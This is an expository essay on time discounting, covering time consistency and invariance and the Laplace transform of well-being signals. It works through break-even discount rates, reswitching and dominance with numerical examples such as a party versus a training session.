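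Callender reports similar results from a study in rural Nigeria by Janssens and colleagues (2017), in which 43.4 per cent of subjects were inconsistent but only about half of these also violated stationarity. He concludes that many non-stationary people, "perhaps most", violate invariance but not consistency. Halevy's figures support "many" better than "most". If exactly half of Halevy's students were consistent, then about an eighth of all the students were consistent but non-stationary, and a quarter were inconsistent and non-stationary.

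### Weights that follow the calendar

An agent can be consistent without discounting exponentially if she attaches her weights to dates instead of delays. Suppose the woman choosing between $100 and $110 gives a weight of 1 to the first week of May, perhaps because her rent is due then, and 0.5 to each of the next two weeks. In the first week she plans to wait for the $110. A week later she still compares 50 with 55, so she waits, and the dealer cannot sell her claim back to her. But her preferences are not time-invariant, because she would wait a week for an extra $10 in the second week but not in the first.

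Mortality gives a more common example. A woman of 60 who discounts only for her risk of death gives well-being at 90 a weight of S(90)/S(60), where S is the chance of living from birth to a given age. When she reaches 70, the weight becomes S(90)/S(70). The weights on all later ages have risen by the same factor, S(60)/S(70), so she still prefers the same plans, even though her discount rate rises as she gets older.

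*Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice* extends the point to groups. If people with different discount rates decide together and no one person dictates the choice, their joint preferences cannot be stationary. The paper argues that the group can still be time consistent if it gives up time invariance.

Schwarz objects that invariance requires more than steady tastes. He imagines someone who likes wine now and then but not every day. She had none yesterday and will have none tomorrow, so she wants a glass today. She knows she will have wine in nine days, so she does not want it in ten. These preferences violate stationarity, but when day ten comes she will still not want wine. They also violate invariance, although her taste for occasional wine never changes. Schwarz concludes that Halevy's result assumes an outcome's value does not depend on what comes before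 or after it, though Halevy says he imposes no such restriction.

The algebra holds either way, and the dispute is over what counts as the same outcome on two days. In a model built on the well-being signal, the second glass can have a lower w(t) without any change to the discount function. This does not work for one of Callender's examples, in which someone enjoys fish just as much on the second night but still prefers not to eat it two nights running. Her preference is about the pattern of her meals, which a sum over separate moments cannot express.

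### Callender's case against the exponential standard

Callender finds stationarity unconvincing on its own, so he builds the best case he can for it before rejecting it. Time consistency protects an agent from exploitation. Time invariance follows from the idea, which he finds in Henry Sidgwick and John Rawls, that an event's date alone is no reason to care more or less about it. Time consistency and time invariance together imply stationarity, which, with the usual background axioms, makes the weight exponential.

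Callender thinks the threat of exploitation is weak. The dealer has to know when his customer will change her mind and what she will pay, and most people never meet such a dealer. A non-exponential weight may also never lead to a reversal within a lifetime. Weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.24 are not exponential, but they differ from the exponential 1, 0.5 and 0.25 only in the last period, and the agent may never face a choice that depends on the difference. This is a good reply to the claim that every inconsistent agent will lose money. It is a weaker reply to Strotz's original worry, since the woman who planned to wait for $110 defeats her own plan with no dealer involved. Callender accepts that making a plan and sticking to it seems to be a sign of rationality.

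His stronger objection to consistency is that people change. They learn, forget and acquire new values. If someone explained his bright orange car by saying he had wanted one ten years earlier, the answer would seem strange rather than rational. If we required consistency only of a person's deepest preferences, such as a preference for whichever ice cream she most enjoys at the time, an economist could explain away any reversal by finding a deeper preference that had stayed the same, and no experiment could show that anyone was inconsistent.

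Callender objects to invariance because he thinks time is hard to separate from what comes with it. Defenders of invariance allow discounting for uncertainty or ageing and object only to "pure" time preference, which depends only on when something happens. Callender replies that people age in every world governed by laws like ours. A world in which time passes without such changes may be too remote to guide their choices.

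He also points out that the exponential standard rules out very little. An agent whose half-life of concern is one day can consistently plan to spend her whole fortune on a wild weekend. On Monday she may regret it, because the pleasure is over and now counts for little to her. The formula e^(−ρt) doesn't cover that regret unless it is extended to the past, where it would give the distant past more weight than yesterday. Steep, non-exponential discounting may be the best response to serious danger or scarcity, so treating it as a defect of character could lead to the wrong policy.

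Still, he grants that the standard fits some cases well. Someone who sets an alarm for work can expect to be roughly the same person in the morning, with the same need for an income.

### The argument from temporal neutrality

*Temporal Neutrality Implies Exponential Temporal Discounting* (Callender, 2023) gives a newer argument for the exponential weight. An event's tensed location (past, present or future) changes as time passes, while its tenseless location, its place on the calendar, does not. If tensed location does not matter, an agent's ranking of two events stays the same as they draw nearer, so she is time consistent. If tenseless location does not matter, her ranking stays the same when the events and the moment of choice are moved along the calendar by the same amount, so she is time invariant. Time consistency and time invariance together imply stationarity.

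Callender acknowledges that both premises are open to dispute. The first is threatened by changing tastes, and he suggests that the argument may apply only to people whose preferences are stable. The second looks false as it stands, because dates do matter. Strotz gives the example of a man who wants champagne on his birthday and values it much less if it arrives late. A defender could again restrict the principle, this time to pure time preference, but Callender finds that unpromising. He prefers a reply by Katie Steele (2021), who would count the birthday as part of the utility of the champagne, so that the discount function deals only with distance from the present. This raises the same problem as the well-being signal did, because if economists can put any preference about dates into utility, they can no longer use behaviour to test invariance.

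Taken literally, the premises also seem to require a discount rate of zero. An agent with a positive rate gives an event more weight the closer it is to the present, so its tensed location matters to her even though her rankings of future events never change. Callender treats this stronger requirement as a separate principle, strict temporal neutrality. The conditions he actually uses are weaker and determine only the shape of the weight, not the value of ρ.

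### When tastes change but the schedule stays

Governments apply fixed schedules of discount rates even though officials and their values change. In the discussion paper *Separating Discounting from Changing Utility*, Webb (2026) asks what principle would justify this. In his model, the decision-maker at each date judges outcomes by current tastes, as if they would never change, but uses the same weights for delays every time.

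To separate weights from tastes, Webb uses a comparison he calls a time tradeoff. Suppose an official finds two plans equally good, one with ordinary air quality in 2040 and the other with the same ordinary air quality in 2050 and 2051. The air then improves by the same amount in each of those years, and nothing else changes. If the official still finds the plans equally good, 2040 has the same weight as 2050 and 2051 together. In Webb's model, whether the plans stay equally good depends only on the discount schedule, not on how much the official likes clean air.

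He then proves that, given some basic axioms, using one schedule at every date is equivalent to a condition called time tradeoff invariance. Under this condition, two stretches of time that have equal weight today still have equal weight when they and the date of decision all move later by the same amount, even if tastes have changed. A constant rate also requires time tradeoff consistency, under which two stretches with equal weight today still have equal weight when the date of decision moves later but the stretches keep their calendar dates.

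The United States currently recommends a constant discount rate of 2 per cent a year for public projects, which meets both conditions. The United Kingdom uses 3.5 per cent for delays of up to 30 years, 3 per cent for 31 to 75 years, and 2.5 per cent beyond that, so its rates violate time tradeoff consistency. Suppose British officials in 2026 compare a benefit in 2060 with one three times as large in 2095, applying each rate to the years of delay within its band. The 35 years between the two benefits all fall in the 3 per cent band, so the later benefit is worth 1.07 times the earlier one, and they choose it. In 2056 most of those 35 years fall in the 3.5 per cent band. The later benefit is then worth only 0.94 times the earlier one, so officials with the same tastes would reverse the decision. At the American rate, the later benefit is worth 1.5 times the earlier one in both 2026 and 2056.

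Webb's theorems show what a government commits itself to by adopting a schedule, but they give no independent reason to accept that commitment. They partly answer Callender's objection about changing selves, because they require agreement over time only about the weights. An official in 2056 may still overturn a 2026 decision because values have changed, but not because the benefits are closer.

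## The effects of an action as a Laplace transform

An agent with a fixed discount rate needs only one number for each action. To see how her choice would change with the rate, we need U(ρ) for every ρ. For the woman choosing between a holiday and a training course, with time in days, the holiday's total is 10(1 − e^(−7ρ))/ρ and the course's total is e^(−365ρ)(1 − e^(−365ρ))/ρ. If her half-life of concern is one year, ρ is about 0.0019 per day, and the formulas give 69.5 and 132 points, as before. Both formulas are Laplace transforms, and with a few rules about these transforms we can write such formulas without working out an integral each time.

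### What the transform does

An integral transform turns one function into another. It takes a function f(t), multiplies it by a second function that contains both t and a new variable s, and integrates over t. The result depends only on s. In the Laplace transform, the multiplier is e^(−st):

F(s) = ∫₀^∞ f(t) e^(−st) dt

With w in place of f and ρ in place of s, this is the definition of U(ρ). The discounted total, as a function of the discount rate, is therefore the Laplace transform of the well-being signal. The transform has one value for each rate, and each value depends on the whole signal because every moment has some weight at every rate.

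The easiest case is a pleasure that starts at a points a day and fades at the rate λ (lambda), so that w(t) = ae^(−λt). Multiplying by the discount weight e^(−ρt) gives ae^(−(ρ+λ)t), so the fading rate and the discount rate add, just as impatience and a constant hazard do. The area under e^(−kt) from t = 0 onward is 1/k, so the total is a/(ρ + λ).

### From cash flows to well-being

Engineers and physicists used the Laplace transform long before anyone applied it to discounting. Grubbström (1967), in *On The Application of the Laplace Transform to Certain Economic Problems*, argued that a discount factor can always be written as an exponential, so the present value of a cash flow, certain or uncertain, has a very simple form as a Laplace transform. Buser (1986) made the same connection for finance researchers in a five-page note, *LaPlace Transforms as Present Value Rules*. According to Ely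 (2022), in *The LaPlace Transform as Stochastic Present Value*, Buser wanted to use the tables of transforms that mathematicians had already compiled.

The algebra is the same whether the signal is measured in pounds or points of well-being. In *La transformada de Laplace en economía*, Lomelí and Rumbos apply the transform to u(c(t)), the utility of consumption at each date, and obtain its discounted total.

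Unlike U(ρ), the present value of a cash flow is a price, because someone who can borrow and lend at the rate r can exchange the whole flow for that sum today. Nobody can trade next year's well-being for well-being now, so U(ρ) only ranks actions for an agent with discount rate ρ. The market does not set ρ either, since, as Ramsey pointed out, the interest rate on money can differ from the rate at which a person discounts well-being itself. The philosophical essay *Discounting the Future* calls the second rate a pure discount rate.

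Payments also add up, but the values of events may not, since the value of a beer, for example, depends on what comes before and after it. The rules below apply to well-being signals once someone has worked them out.

### A table of effects

In the table, a and c are in points a day, A is in points, and λ, ω and ρ are per day.

| Effect on well-being | Signal | Transform | Plain meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
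| Brief pulse now | A points all at once | A | Worth the same at every rate |
| Lasting change | c | c/ρ | Halving the rate doubles the total |
| Change that stops after T days | c until day T, then 0 | c(1 − e^(−ρT))/ρ | A lasting change minus the same change starting T days later |
| Pleasure that fades at rate λ | ae^(−λt) | a/(ρ + λ) | Fading works like extra discounting |
| Benefit that builds up to c | c(1 − e^(−λt)) | (c/ρ) × λ/(ρ + λ) | A lasting change, reduced because it takes time to arrive |
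| Any effect, delayed by d days | w(t − d), starting on day d | e^(−ρd)U(ρ) | Each added day of delay shrinks the total by the same proportion |
| Swings that start upward | a sin(ωt) | aω/(ρ² + ω²) | Good and bad spells largely cancel for a patient agent |

The pulse is an idealisation that Lomelí and Rumbos construct by making a block of fixed area narrower and taller without limit. They compare it to a hammer blow or an unexpected capital gain. It is a good approximation when an effect is short compared with the half-life of concern. The woman's holiday lasts seven days, but with a half-life of thirty years its total is almost exactly that of a 70-point pulse.

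The total value of the fading pleasure depends mainly on the larger of ρ and λ. If the pleasure fades much faster than the agent discounts, the total is close to a/λ, and a small change in ρ barely changes it. If she discounts much faster than the pleasure fades, the total is close to a/ρ, the same as for a lasting change. For example, an agent whose discounting has a half-life of a day values a new car she will enjoy for ten years almost as highly as one she will enjoy forever.

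Mathematicians usually let the variable of the transform be a complex number. Ely interprets its real part as a discount rate and its imaginary part as the frequency of a cycle. He warns that Buser's short argument hides this change of meaning. We need only real discount rates to rank actions.

### Adding effects together

The transform is linear. If one signal has the total U₁(ρ) and another has U₂(ρ), their sum has the total U₁(ρ) + U₂(ρ), and doubling a signal doubles its total. We can therefore split an action with several effects into parts that each match a line in the table, then add their totals. Likewise, the transform of the difference signal Δw(t) is the difference between the two actions' transforms.

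Because the transform is linear and an expected value is a weighted sum, the expected total under uncertainty is the transform of the expected signal. Suppose a promotion would permanently raise a worker's well-being by c. Her chance of getting it is the same at every moment until she does, and the average wait is five years. The probability that she has been promoted by time t, in years, is 1 − e^(−0.2t). Her expected signal is c(1 − e^(−0.2t)), which has the same form as a benefit that builds up gradually, and her expected total is (c/ρ) × 0.2/(ρ + 0.2).

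A promotion guaranteed in exactly five years would be worth (c/ρ)e^(−5ρ). With a half-life of thirty years, the uncertain and fixed dates give almost the same total, with c/ρ multiplied by 0.896 and 0.891 respectively. With a half-life of one year, the factors are 0.224 and 0.031, so the uncertain promotion is worth about seven times as much. An impatient worker weights the chance of an early promotion heavily and loses little if it comes after five years, because a five-year wait already removes most of the value.

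### A party and a training session

Suppose someone has a free evening and can go to a party or do a hard training session at the gym. The party changes her well-being by 10e^(−2t), where t is time in days. Her well-being starts 10 points a day above its usual level, and the effect halves about every eight hours. From the table, the transform of this effect is 10/(ρ + 2).

The training session changes her well-being by −4e^(−2t) + e^(−0.1t). The first term is discomfort and tiredness, which fade as quickly as the pleasure of the party. The second is a benefit to her mood and energy, which halves only about once a week. She begins at −3 points a day, gets back to her usual level after about 17 hours, and reaches a peak of 0.75 points a day above it on the third day. By linearity, the transform of the whole signal is

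−4/(ρ + 2) + 1/(ρ + 0.1).

At a discount rate of 0.5 per day, for instance, the discomfort comes to −4/2.5 = −1.6 points and the benefit to 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67, for a total of about 0.07. The table gives the totals at three rates.

| Rate ρ, per day | Half-life of concern | Party | Discomfort of training | Benefit of training | Training in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69 days | 4.98 | −1.99 | 9.09 | 7.10 |
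| 0.5 | 33 hours | 4.00 | −1.60 | 1.67 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 17 hours | 3.33 | −1.33 | 0.91 | −0.42 |

At a discount rate of 0.01, she trains. At 0.5, she goes to the party, although training would still be slightly better than an evening with no effect on her well-being. At 1, she would rather do nothing than train.

Between the top and bottom rows, the rate rises a hundredfold, and the party loses a third of its value while the benefit of training loses nine tenths. The benefit loses more because it comes later. If ρ rises slightly, the weight on a moment at delay t falls by a fraction proportional to t. An effect's total therefore falls by a fraction proportional to the average delay of its well-being, computed with the discount weights. For a fading pleasure, that average is 1/(ρ + λ). At a rate of 0.01, it is half a day for the party and nine days for the benefit of training. Raising the rate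 to 0.02 reduces the party's total by about 0.5 per cent and the benefit's by about 8 per cent.

Because the transform is linear, the last term halves if she has only an even chance of getting any benefit from the session. At a rate of 0.01, the expected total for training is then 2.56 points, so she goes to the party.

### Changes in the signal

Sometimes it is easier to say how well-being changes than what level it reaches. Suppose the signal starts at w(0) and rises by c for good after d days. Its total is w(0)/ρ + ce^(−ρd)/ρ. Multiplying by ρ gives the normalised total, w(0) + ce^(−ρd), which is the starting level plus the later change, discounted from the day it happens. A smooth signal is a long series of tiny changes, so

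ρU(ρ) = w(0) + ∫₀^∞ w′(t) e^(−ρt) dt,

where w′(t) is the speed at which the signal is changing. Textbooks usually rearrange this as the derivative rule: the transform of w′ is ρU(ρ) − w(0). It is the continuous counterpart of the formula in which Kimball and Willis relate total mood, the sum of yearly changes in flow utility, to total flow utility.

The rule is most useful when well-being depends on something that accumulates and wears away. Lomelí and Rumbos use it for a firm's capital, which grows through investment and depreciates at a constant rate. The same equation can describe fitness. Let f(t) be the well-being a person gets from being fit, let x(t) be what her exercise adds to it each day, and suppose fitness fades at the rate λ. Then f′(t) = x(t) − λf(t). Taking the transform of both sides gives

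ρF(ρ) − f(0) = X(ρ) − λF(ρ), so F(ρ) = (f(0) + X(ρ))/(ρ + λ).

F and X are the transforms of f and x. The transform turns an equation about how fast fitness changes into algebra, so we can find the discounted total without solving for fitness on any particular day. If she starts at 5 points a day, and each day adds 1 point to that level and loses a tenth of it, her total at a discount rate of 0.01 is (5 + 100)/0.11, or about 955 points. Staying at 10 points a day, the level she eventually approaches, would give 1,000.

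The derivative rule also helps analyze the swings in the table of effects. Let W(t) be the undiscounted running total of well-being up to time t. Its derivative is w(t) and it starts at zero, so U(ρ) equals ρ times the transform of W. The discounted total is therefore a weighted average of the running total, with weights ρe^(−ρt).

Suppose a person's mood follows a 28-day cycle, ranging from 3 points a day above its usual level to 3 points a day below, and starts at the usual level and rises. Her running total climbs to 26.7 points after two weeks, returns to zero after four, and then repeats. At a discount rate of 0.01 per day, her discounted total is 13.3, about the middle of that range. If the same cycle starts at its peak, the running total swings between +13.4 and −13.4, and the discounted total is only 0.6. The two signals differ only in where the cycle begins, so they have the same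 highs and lows and the same long-run average of zero.

### Repeated activities

Most activities happen more than once. Suppose every unit of an activity sets off the same response in well-being, r(t), where t is the time since that unit. Its transform is R(ρ). A unit that takes place s days from now is worth e^(−ρs)R(ρ), by the delay rule. The whole schedule is worth R(ρ) times the sum of the weights e^(−ρs), and that sum is the transform X(ρ) of the schedule itself. So

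U(ρ) = X(ρ) × R(ρ).

Without transforms, we would have to add the overlapping responses at every moment, which gives the convolution w(t) = ∫₀^t x(s)r(t − s) ds. The Laplace transform replaces this convolution with a multiplication.

The schedule for a programme of ten training sessions, one every three days starting today, has the transform 1 + e^(−3ρ) + e^(−6ρ) + ... + e^(−27ρ). At a discount rate of 0.01 this is 8.77, and multiplying it by the 7.10 points a single session is worth at that rate gives 62.3 points. At 0.5 the ten sessions count as only 1.29 sessions held today, and the programme is worth 0.09 points. At 1 they count as 1.05, and the programme is worth −0.45 points.

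X(ρ) is positive for any schedule of sessions, so the value of a programme has the same sign as the value of one session today. An agent with a rate of 1 therefore cannot make training worthwhile by doing more of it, doing less of it or starting later. People sometimes find that a programme is worth starting when a single session is not, perhaps because the tenth session hurts less than the first. In that case the product rule does not apply, because the responses to the sessions are not identical.

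Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, tested a model of this kind against people's reports of their happiness. In the main experiment, 26 people made 150 choices between a certain sum of money and a gamble. After every two or three choices, they moved a slider to show how happy they felt at that moment. The model adds up the effects of past events, each of which shrinks by a constant factor with every further trial. The best-fitting factor averaged 0.61, so a £1 prize from five trials ago had 8 per cent of the effect of one just received. If later well-being is not discounted, the total effect of an event is 1/(1 − 0.61), or about 2.6, times its initial effect.

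On average, the model accounted for 47 per cent of the variation in a person's ratings. It did better than versions that didn't require the effects to fade exponentially, even after a penalty for complexity. The researchers then ran a shorter version of the experiment as a phone game with 18,420 unpaid players and found the same pattern. A preregistered replication by Vanhasbroeck and colleagues (2021) mostly confirmed the results, according to the study's entry in FORRT's atlas of replications, *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*.

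This is good support for exponentially fading responses over a few minutes of gambling, but it is much less favourable to the idea that each pound produces the same response. The participants started with £20 and finished with £28.51 on average, but were no happier at the end. The events that best explained their ratings were certain rewards, the expected value of a gamble they had chosen, and the surprise when its result was better or worse than expected. Surprise had more effect per pound than expected value. Rutledge and colleagues conclude that momentary happiness reflects whether things are going better than expected rather than how well they are going.

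In a later experiment, reported in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, the models again included fading responses, but the results cast further doubt on the role of money. A model based on the probability of winning and how surprising each win or loss was, ignoring the size of the prize, explained 58 per cent of the variation in ratings when the odds were stable and 62 per cent when they changed. A model based on expected value and surprises about the amount explained 43 and 48 per cent, respectively.

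For the product rule to hold, the input x(t) would then have to be a schedule of surprises. Someone who plans a party every Friday can't also plan to be pleasantly surprised by each one. If she comes to expect the parties, multiplying the value of the first one by the number of weekends will overstate their effect on her mood, even with the right discount weights. Whether it also overstates their effect on her well-being depends on whether w(t) should record mood.

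### One rate is not enough to identify a life

The total at a single discount rate leaves out most of the information in the signal. An agent with a discount rate of 0.5 per day ranks these four signals equally.

| Signal | Total at 0.01 | Total at 0.5 | Total at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The party, 10e^(−2t) | 4.98 | 4 | 3.33 |
| A pulse of 4 points now | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 extra points a day for ever | 200 | 4 | 2 |
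| Nothing for ten days, then a pulse of 594 points | 537 | 4 | 0.03 |

This agent values one evening of fun and a permanent improvement equally. At the other two rates, the four signals have quite different totals.

If two signals have the same discounted total at every discount rate, they are the same signal, except perhaps at isolated moments, which don't affect an integral. *Inverse Laplace transform* credits Mathias Lerch with first proving this in 1903. Anyone who knew U(ρ) exactly for every ρ could therefore, in principle, work out how well things were going at each moment of the agent's life, apart from such isolated exceptions.

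We can recover a signal from its discounted totals at a few rates if we already know what kind of signal it is. Suppose it is a single pulse of unknown size and delay, with totals of 4 at a rate of 0.5 per day and 0.027 at a rate of 1 per day. Raising the rate from 0.5 to 1 divides the total by e^(0.5d), where d is the delay in days. The ratio is about 148, so the delay is ten days and the size of the pulse is 4 × e^5 ≈ 594 points. For signals in general, no finite list of rates is enough, because two different signals can have the same totals at every rate on the list.

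*Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain* (Masset, Tano and colleagues, 2025) applies this to learning from rewards. A standard learning program with one discount factor stores a single value for each situation, so a high value could mean either a small reward soon or a large one later. In its simulations, a track of 15 positions held one reward, whose size and timing varied between rounds. Programs that learned values with several discount factors could report when the reward would come, whatever its size.

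The researchers then looked for the same thing in mice. They taught eight mice that four smells predicted water after 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds, and recorded 50 neurons that release dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from reward. The neurons responded less to smells that predicted a longer delay, and this decline was steep in some neurons and gentle in others. Masset and colleagues could estimate when the mouse expected its water by applying an approximate inverse of the transform to the responses of all the neurons together. A model in which all neurons shared one average discount factor did worse. This shows that the timing can be read from the neurons, but not that the mouse's brain uses the same calculation.

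Recovering a whole signal in this way is far harder than recovering the date of one reward. *The Bad Truth about Laplace's Transform* (Epstein and Schotland, 2008) shows that tiny errors in the transform can cause huge errors in the recovered signal. In the paper's example, someone who knows the transform to ten significant digits can recover the signal only to an accuracy of about 0.1.

Rapid ups and downs in well-being are the hardest part to recover, because they barely affect the discounted totals. Suppose a woman's well-being swings between 10 points a day above its usual level and 10 points a day below it, once every hour, for the rest of her life. These swings add at most a/ω, or 0.07 points, to her discounted total at any discount rate (see the last row of the table of effects), so her totals are almost the same as if her well-being never changed.

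## How the ranking of two actions depends on the discount rate

An agent takes the first of two actions if ΔU(ρ), the discounted total of the difference signal, is positive, and the second if it is negative. For the training session against the party, subtracting one transform from the other gives

ΔU(ρ) = 1/(ρ + 0.1) − 14/(ρ + 2).

This is positive at a rate of 0.01 per day and negative at 0.5, so she is indifferent at some rate in between. To see how patience affects her choice, we need to find every rate at which the sign changes.

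### Very high and very low rates

Applying the derivative rule twice, first to w and then to w′, gives

U(ρ) = w(0)/ρ + w′(0)/ρ² + smaller terms.

For a smooth signal, the smaller terms shrink like 1/ρ³ as the discount rate rises. An extremely impatient agent therefore compares how good the two actions are right now and, if they are equally good, how fast each is getting better or worse. Suppose two walks start out equally pleasant. The path through the woods gets better for an hour and then ends in a bog, while the canal path stays the same throughout. At a high enough discount rate, she takes the path through the woods.

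At the start of the evening, training is 13 points a day worse than the party, and the gap is closing at 27.9 points a day per day. At a discount rate of 20 per day, which halves the weight on well-being every 50 minutes, the first two terms give −13/20 + 27.9/400 ≈ −0.58, close to the exact value of −0.59. At a rate of 1 per day, the same two terms give +14.9, but the exact value is −3.8. The approximation therefore works only for agents who look ahead a much shorter time than the effects last.

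If two actions have identical signals for a while, the extremely impatient agent chooses the one whose signal is better just after the signals diverge.

As ρ falls toward zero, ΔU(ρ) approaches the undiscounted total of Δw, if that total is finite. The party is worth 5 points undiscounted and the training session 8, so a very patient agent chooses to train. If the undiscounted totals are equal, she prefers the action whose well-being comes earlier on average, because even a tiny positive rate discounts later moments more. A permanent difference of c points a day is worth c/ρ, which outweighs any temporary effect once ρ is small enough.

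### Break-even rates

For training compared with the party, setting ΔU(ρ) to zero gives ρ + 2 = 14(ρ + 0.1), so the two break even at a discount rate of 0.6/13, or about 0.046 per day (a half-life of 15 days). Training and doing nothing break even at about 0.53 per day (a half-life of 1.3 days). The party has higher utility than doing nothing at every discount rate.

With a half-life longer than 15 days, she therefore ranks training first, the party second and doing nothing last. Between 1.3 and 15 days, she ranks the party first and training second. Below 1.3 days, she still ranks the party first, but training last.

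A change in an action's payoff can alter a person's choice, just as a change in their discount rate can. If the benefit of training faded at 0.05 per day instead of 0.1, the discount rate at which training and the party are equally good would rise from 0.046 to 0.1 per day. Someone who discounts with a half-life of ten days would then switch from the party to training, even though her discount rate had not changed.

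In 1930 the economist Irving Fisher used break-even rates to compare investments, as Foster and Mitra recount in *Ranking Investment Projects* (2003). He called the rate at which two projects have the same present value the "rate of return over cost". A project's internal rate of return, by contrast, is the rate at which it breaks even with doing nothing. In 1955 Armen Alchian showed that ranking projects by their internal rates of return can give the wrong answer. Training breaks even with doing nothing at 0.53 per day, so at 0.3 it is better than doing nothing, but the party is better still.

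Foster and Mitra give a more extreme example. Project a yields 9 points now, 4 in a year and −17 in two years. Project b yields 5, 8 and −17. The internal rate of return, compounded yearly, is 17 per cent for a and 21 per cent for b. Yet a is better than b at every positive discount rate, because the only difference is that a yields 4 points a year earlier.

### How many break-even rates there can be

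Suppose Δw starts negative and changes sign once, at date c. Multiplying ΔU(ρ) by e^(ρc) measures delays from date c instead of from today, and it doesn't change the sign of ΔU(ρ) because the factor is positive. A loss at an earlier date t now has the weight e^(ρ(c−t)), which grows as ρ rises, while a gain at a later date t has the weight e^(−ρ(t−c)), which shrinks. The product therefore falls as ρ rises, so ΔU(ρ) can cross zero only once.

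If the later gains from the action with the delayed benefit add up to more than its early losses before discounting, there is exactly one break-even rate. Patient agents, whose rates are lower, choose that action, and impatient agents, whose rates are higher, choose the other. If the gains add up to less than the losses, nobody with a positive rate chooses the action with the delayed benefit.

For the woman choosing between a holiday and a training course, a numerical search gives a break-even rate of about 0.0031 per day, which corresponds to a half-life of 221 days. This is the only break-even rate because Δw changes sign only once.

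The argument extends to signals with more sign changes:

1. Choose one of the sign changes, call its date c, and multiply ΔU(ρ) by e^(ρc) as before.
2. Differentiate the result with respect to ρ. This multiplies the effect at each date t by c − t, which is positive before c and negative after it. Everything after c changes sign, so the chosen sign change disappears and the others remain.
3. Between any two rates at which a smooth function is zero, its derivative is zero somewhere. This is Rolle's theorem. ΔU(ρ) therefore has at most one more break-even rate than the new signal, which has one fewer sign change.
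4. Repeat until no sign changes are left. The total of a signal that never changes sign is never zero.

So the number of break-even rates is at most the number of sign changes in Δw. When the effects fall at whole numbers of periods, ΔU is a polynomial in the discount factor δ, and the result is Descartes' rule of signs. Albouy and Fu give this proof for effects at any set of dates in *Some remarks about Descartes' rule of signs* (2014). They credit Jean-Paul de Gua with its main step, in 1741, and Edmond Laguerre with the extension to unequally spaced dates.

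They also prove that we can learn little more than this limit from the signs and dates of the effects. If a difference signal has three sign changes, for example, we can choose the sizes of its effects so that the break-even rates are 1, 2 and 3 per cent, or any other three rates. We need to know the sizes to narrow down the rates.

The two ends of the scale provide one such check. If the very impatient and the very patient agent choose differently, the number of break-even rates is odd. If they choose alike, it is even, and may be zero. (A rate at which ΔU touches zero without changing sign counts twice.)

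### When more patience reverses the choice twice

Suppose someone can queue today for a ticket to a concert tomorrow, and the concert will leave her with a bad hangover the day after. Compared with staying at home, the effects are −1, +5 and −6 points at delays of 0, 1 and 2 days. With δ for the daily discount factor, the total is

−1 + 5δ − 6δ² = −(1 − 2δ)(1 − 3δ),

which is zero when δ is ½ or ⅓ and positive only in between. She goes to the concert if her rate is between ln 2 and ln 3 per day, that is, between 0.69 and 1.10.

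| Half-life of concern | Queue | Concert | Hangover | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week | −1 | 4.53 | −4.92 | −1.39 |
| One day | −1 | 2.50 | −1.50 | 0 |
| 19 hours | −1 | 2.08 | −1.04 | 0.04 |
| 15 hours | −1 | 1.67 | −0.67 | 0 |
| 6 hours | −1 | 0.31 | −0.02 | −0.71 |

An agent with a half-life of concern of six hours stays at home because the queue is immediate and the concert is too far in the future, while one with a half-life of a week stays at home because of the hangover. Refusing the ticket therefore doesn't show whether someone is more or less patient than those who buy it. If an agent's half-life gradually lengthened from six hours to a week, she would start going to such concerts and later stop.

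Economists have debated the same pattern in capital theory, where they call it "reswitching". As the interest rate rises, one method of production can become more profitable than another and then less profitable again.

She would be better off at any discount rate if she could have the concert without the hangover. A similar question arises about whether an investor can stop an investment whose costs come last before those costs fall due. Foster and Mitra mention Amartya Sen's 1975 reply, which used the pesticide DDT as an example. The spraying that improves the harvest also causes the pollution, so a farmer cannot have the better harvest without the pollution.

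The double reversal occurs only for some effect sizes. If the hangover is less than 4 points, the concert is worth having on balance, so every sufficiently patient agent goes and there is one break-even rate. If the hangover is worse than 6.25 points, nobody goes at any discount rate. Between those values, the patient and the impatient both stay at home, while some people with intermediate discount rates go. In the example, the largest possible gain is only about 0.04 points, so nobody would go if the queue were slightly longer.

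The value of 4 comes from the undiscounted running total of Δw, which in the concert example is −1 after the queue, 4 after the concert and −2 after the hangover. This total changes sign twice. If the hangover lowered well-being by only 3 points, the running total would be −1, 4 and 1. It would then change sign only once, although Δw would still change sign twice.

ΔU(ρ) is ρ times the transform of the running total of Δw, by the derivative rule. ΔU(ρ) and this transform are therefore zero at the same positive rates, so we can apply the sign rule to the running total instead of to Δw. This never gives a higher limit on the number of break-even rates, because the running total cannot change sign again until Δw has. For the milder hangover, it reduces the limit from two to one. We can repeat the step with the running total of the running total, and so on.

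Pratt and Hammond (1979) developed a procedure for finding an upper limit on the number of break-even rates between two projects. According to Foster and Mitra, under one of Pratt and Hammond's rules, if the running total never becomes negative, there are no break-even rates and the first project is better at every positive rate.

### Actions that are better at every rate

Agents with different discount rates can still agree on which action is better. Suppose the training session has only a 70 per cent chance of bringing any benefit. Its undiscounted expected total is then −2 + 7 = 5 points, the same as the party's, but the well-being from the party comes earlier. The party therefore dominates, meaning that it is better at every positive discount rate, and it still does if the chance is lower.

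Dominance is useful when people have to decide together and can't agree on a rate. *On multiple discount rates*, by Chambers and Echenique, cites a survey by Martin Weitzman in which more than 2,000 economists gave the rate they would use for long-term projects. The average was 3.96 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.94 percentage points.

Foster and Mitra look for ways to test whether one project dominates another without trying every discount rate. They list each project's returns in successive periods and subtract the second project's returns from the first's. At a discount factor near 0, only the first difference matters, and at a factor near 1, only the sum of the differences does. The first project can dominate only if neither is negative. The concert fails both conditions, since its first effect is −1 and its sum is −2. A project that meets both conditions may still not dominate,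 because the differences in between may make the other project better at some middle rate.

Their partial-sum test is the discrete form of the running-total test. They compare the projects (−2, 2, 3, 4, 3) and (−6, 3, 4, 6, 2). The first is better in the first and last periods and worse in the three between. The differences are 4, −1, −1, −2 and 1, and their running sums are 4, 3, 2, 0 and 1. None of these sums is negative, so the first project is better at every positive discount rate. Each loss comes after enough gains to cover it, and discounting gives the earlier gains more weight.

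This argument uses only the fact that the weights decline. Foster and Mitra prove that the partial-sum test is exact if the discount rate may differ from period to period. A project that passes is better under every declining set of weights. If some partial sum is negative, the total is also negative under weights that stay close to 1 up to that period and then drop close to 0.

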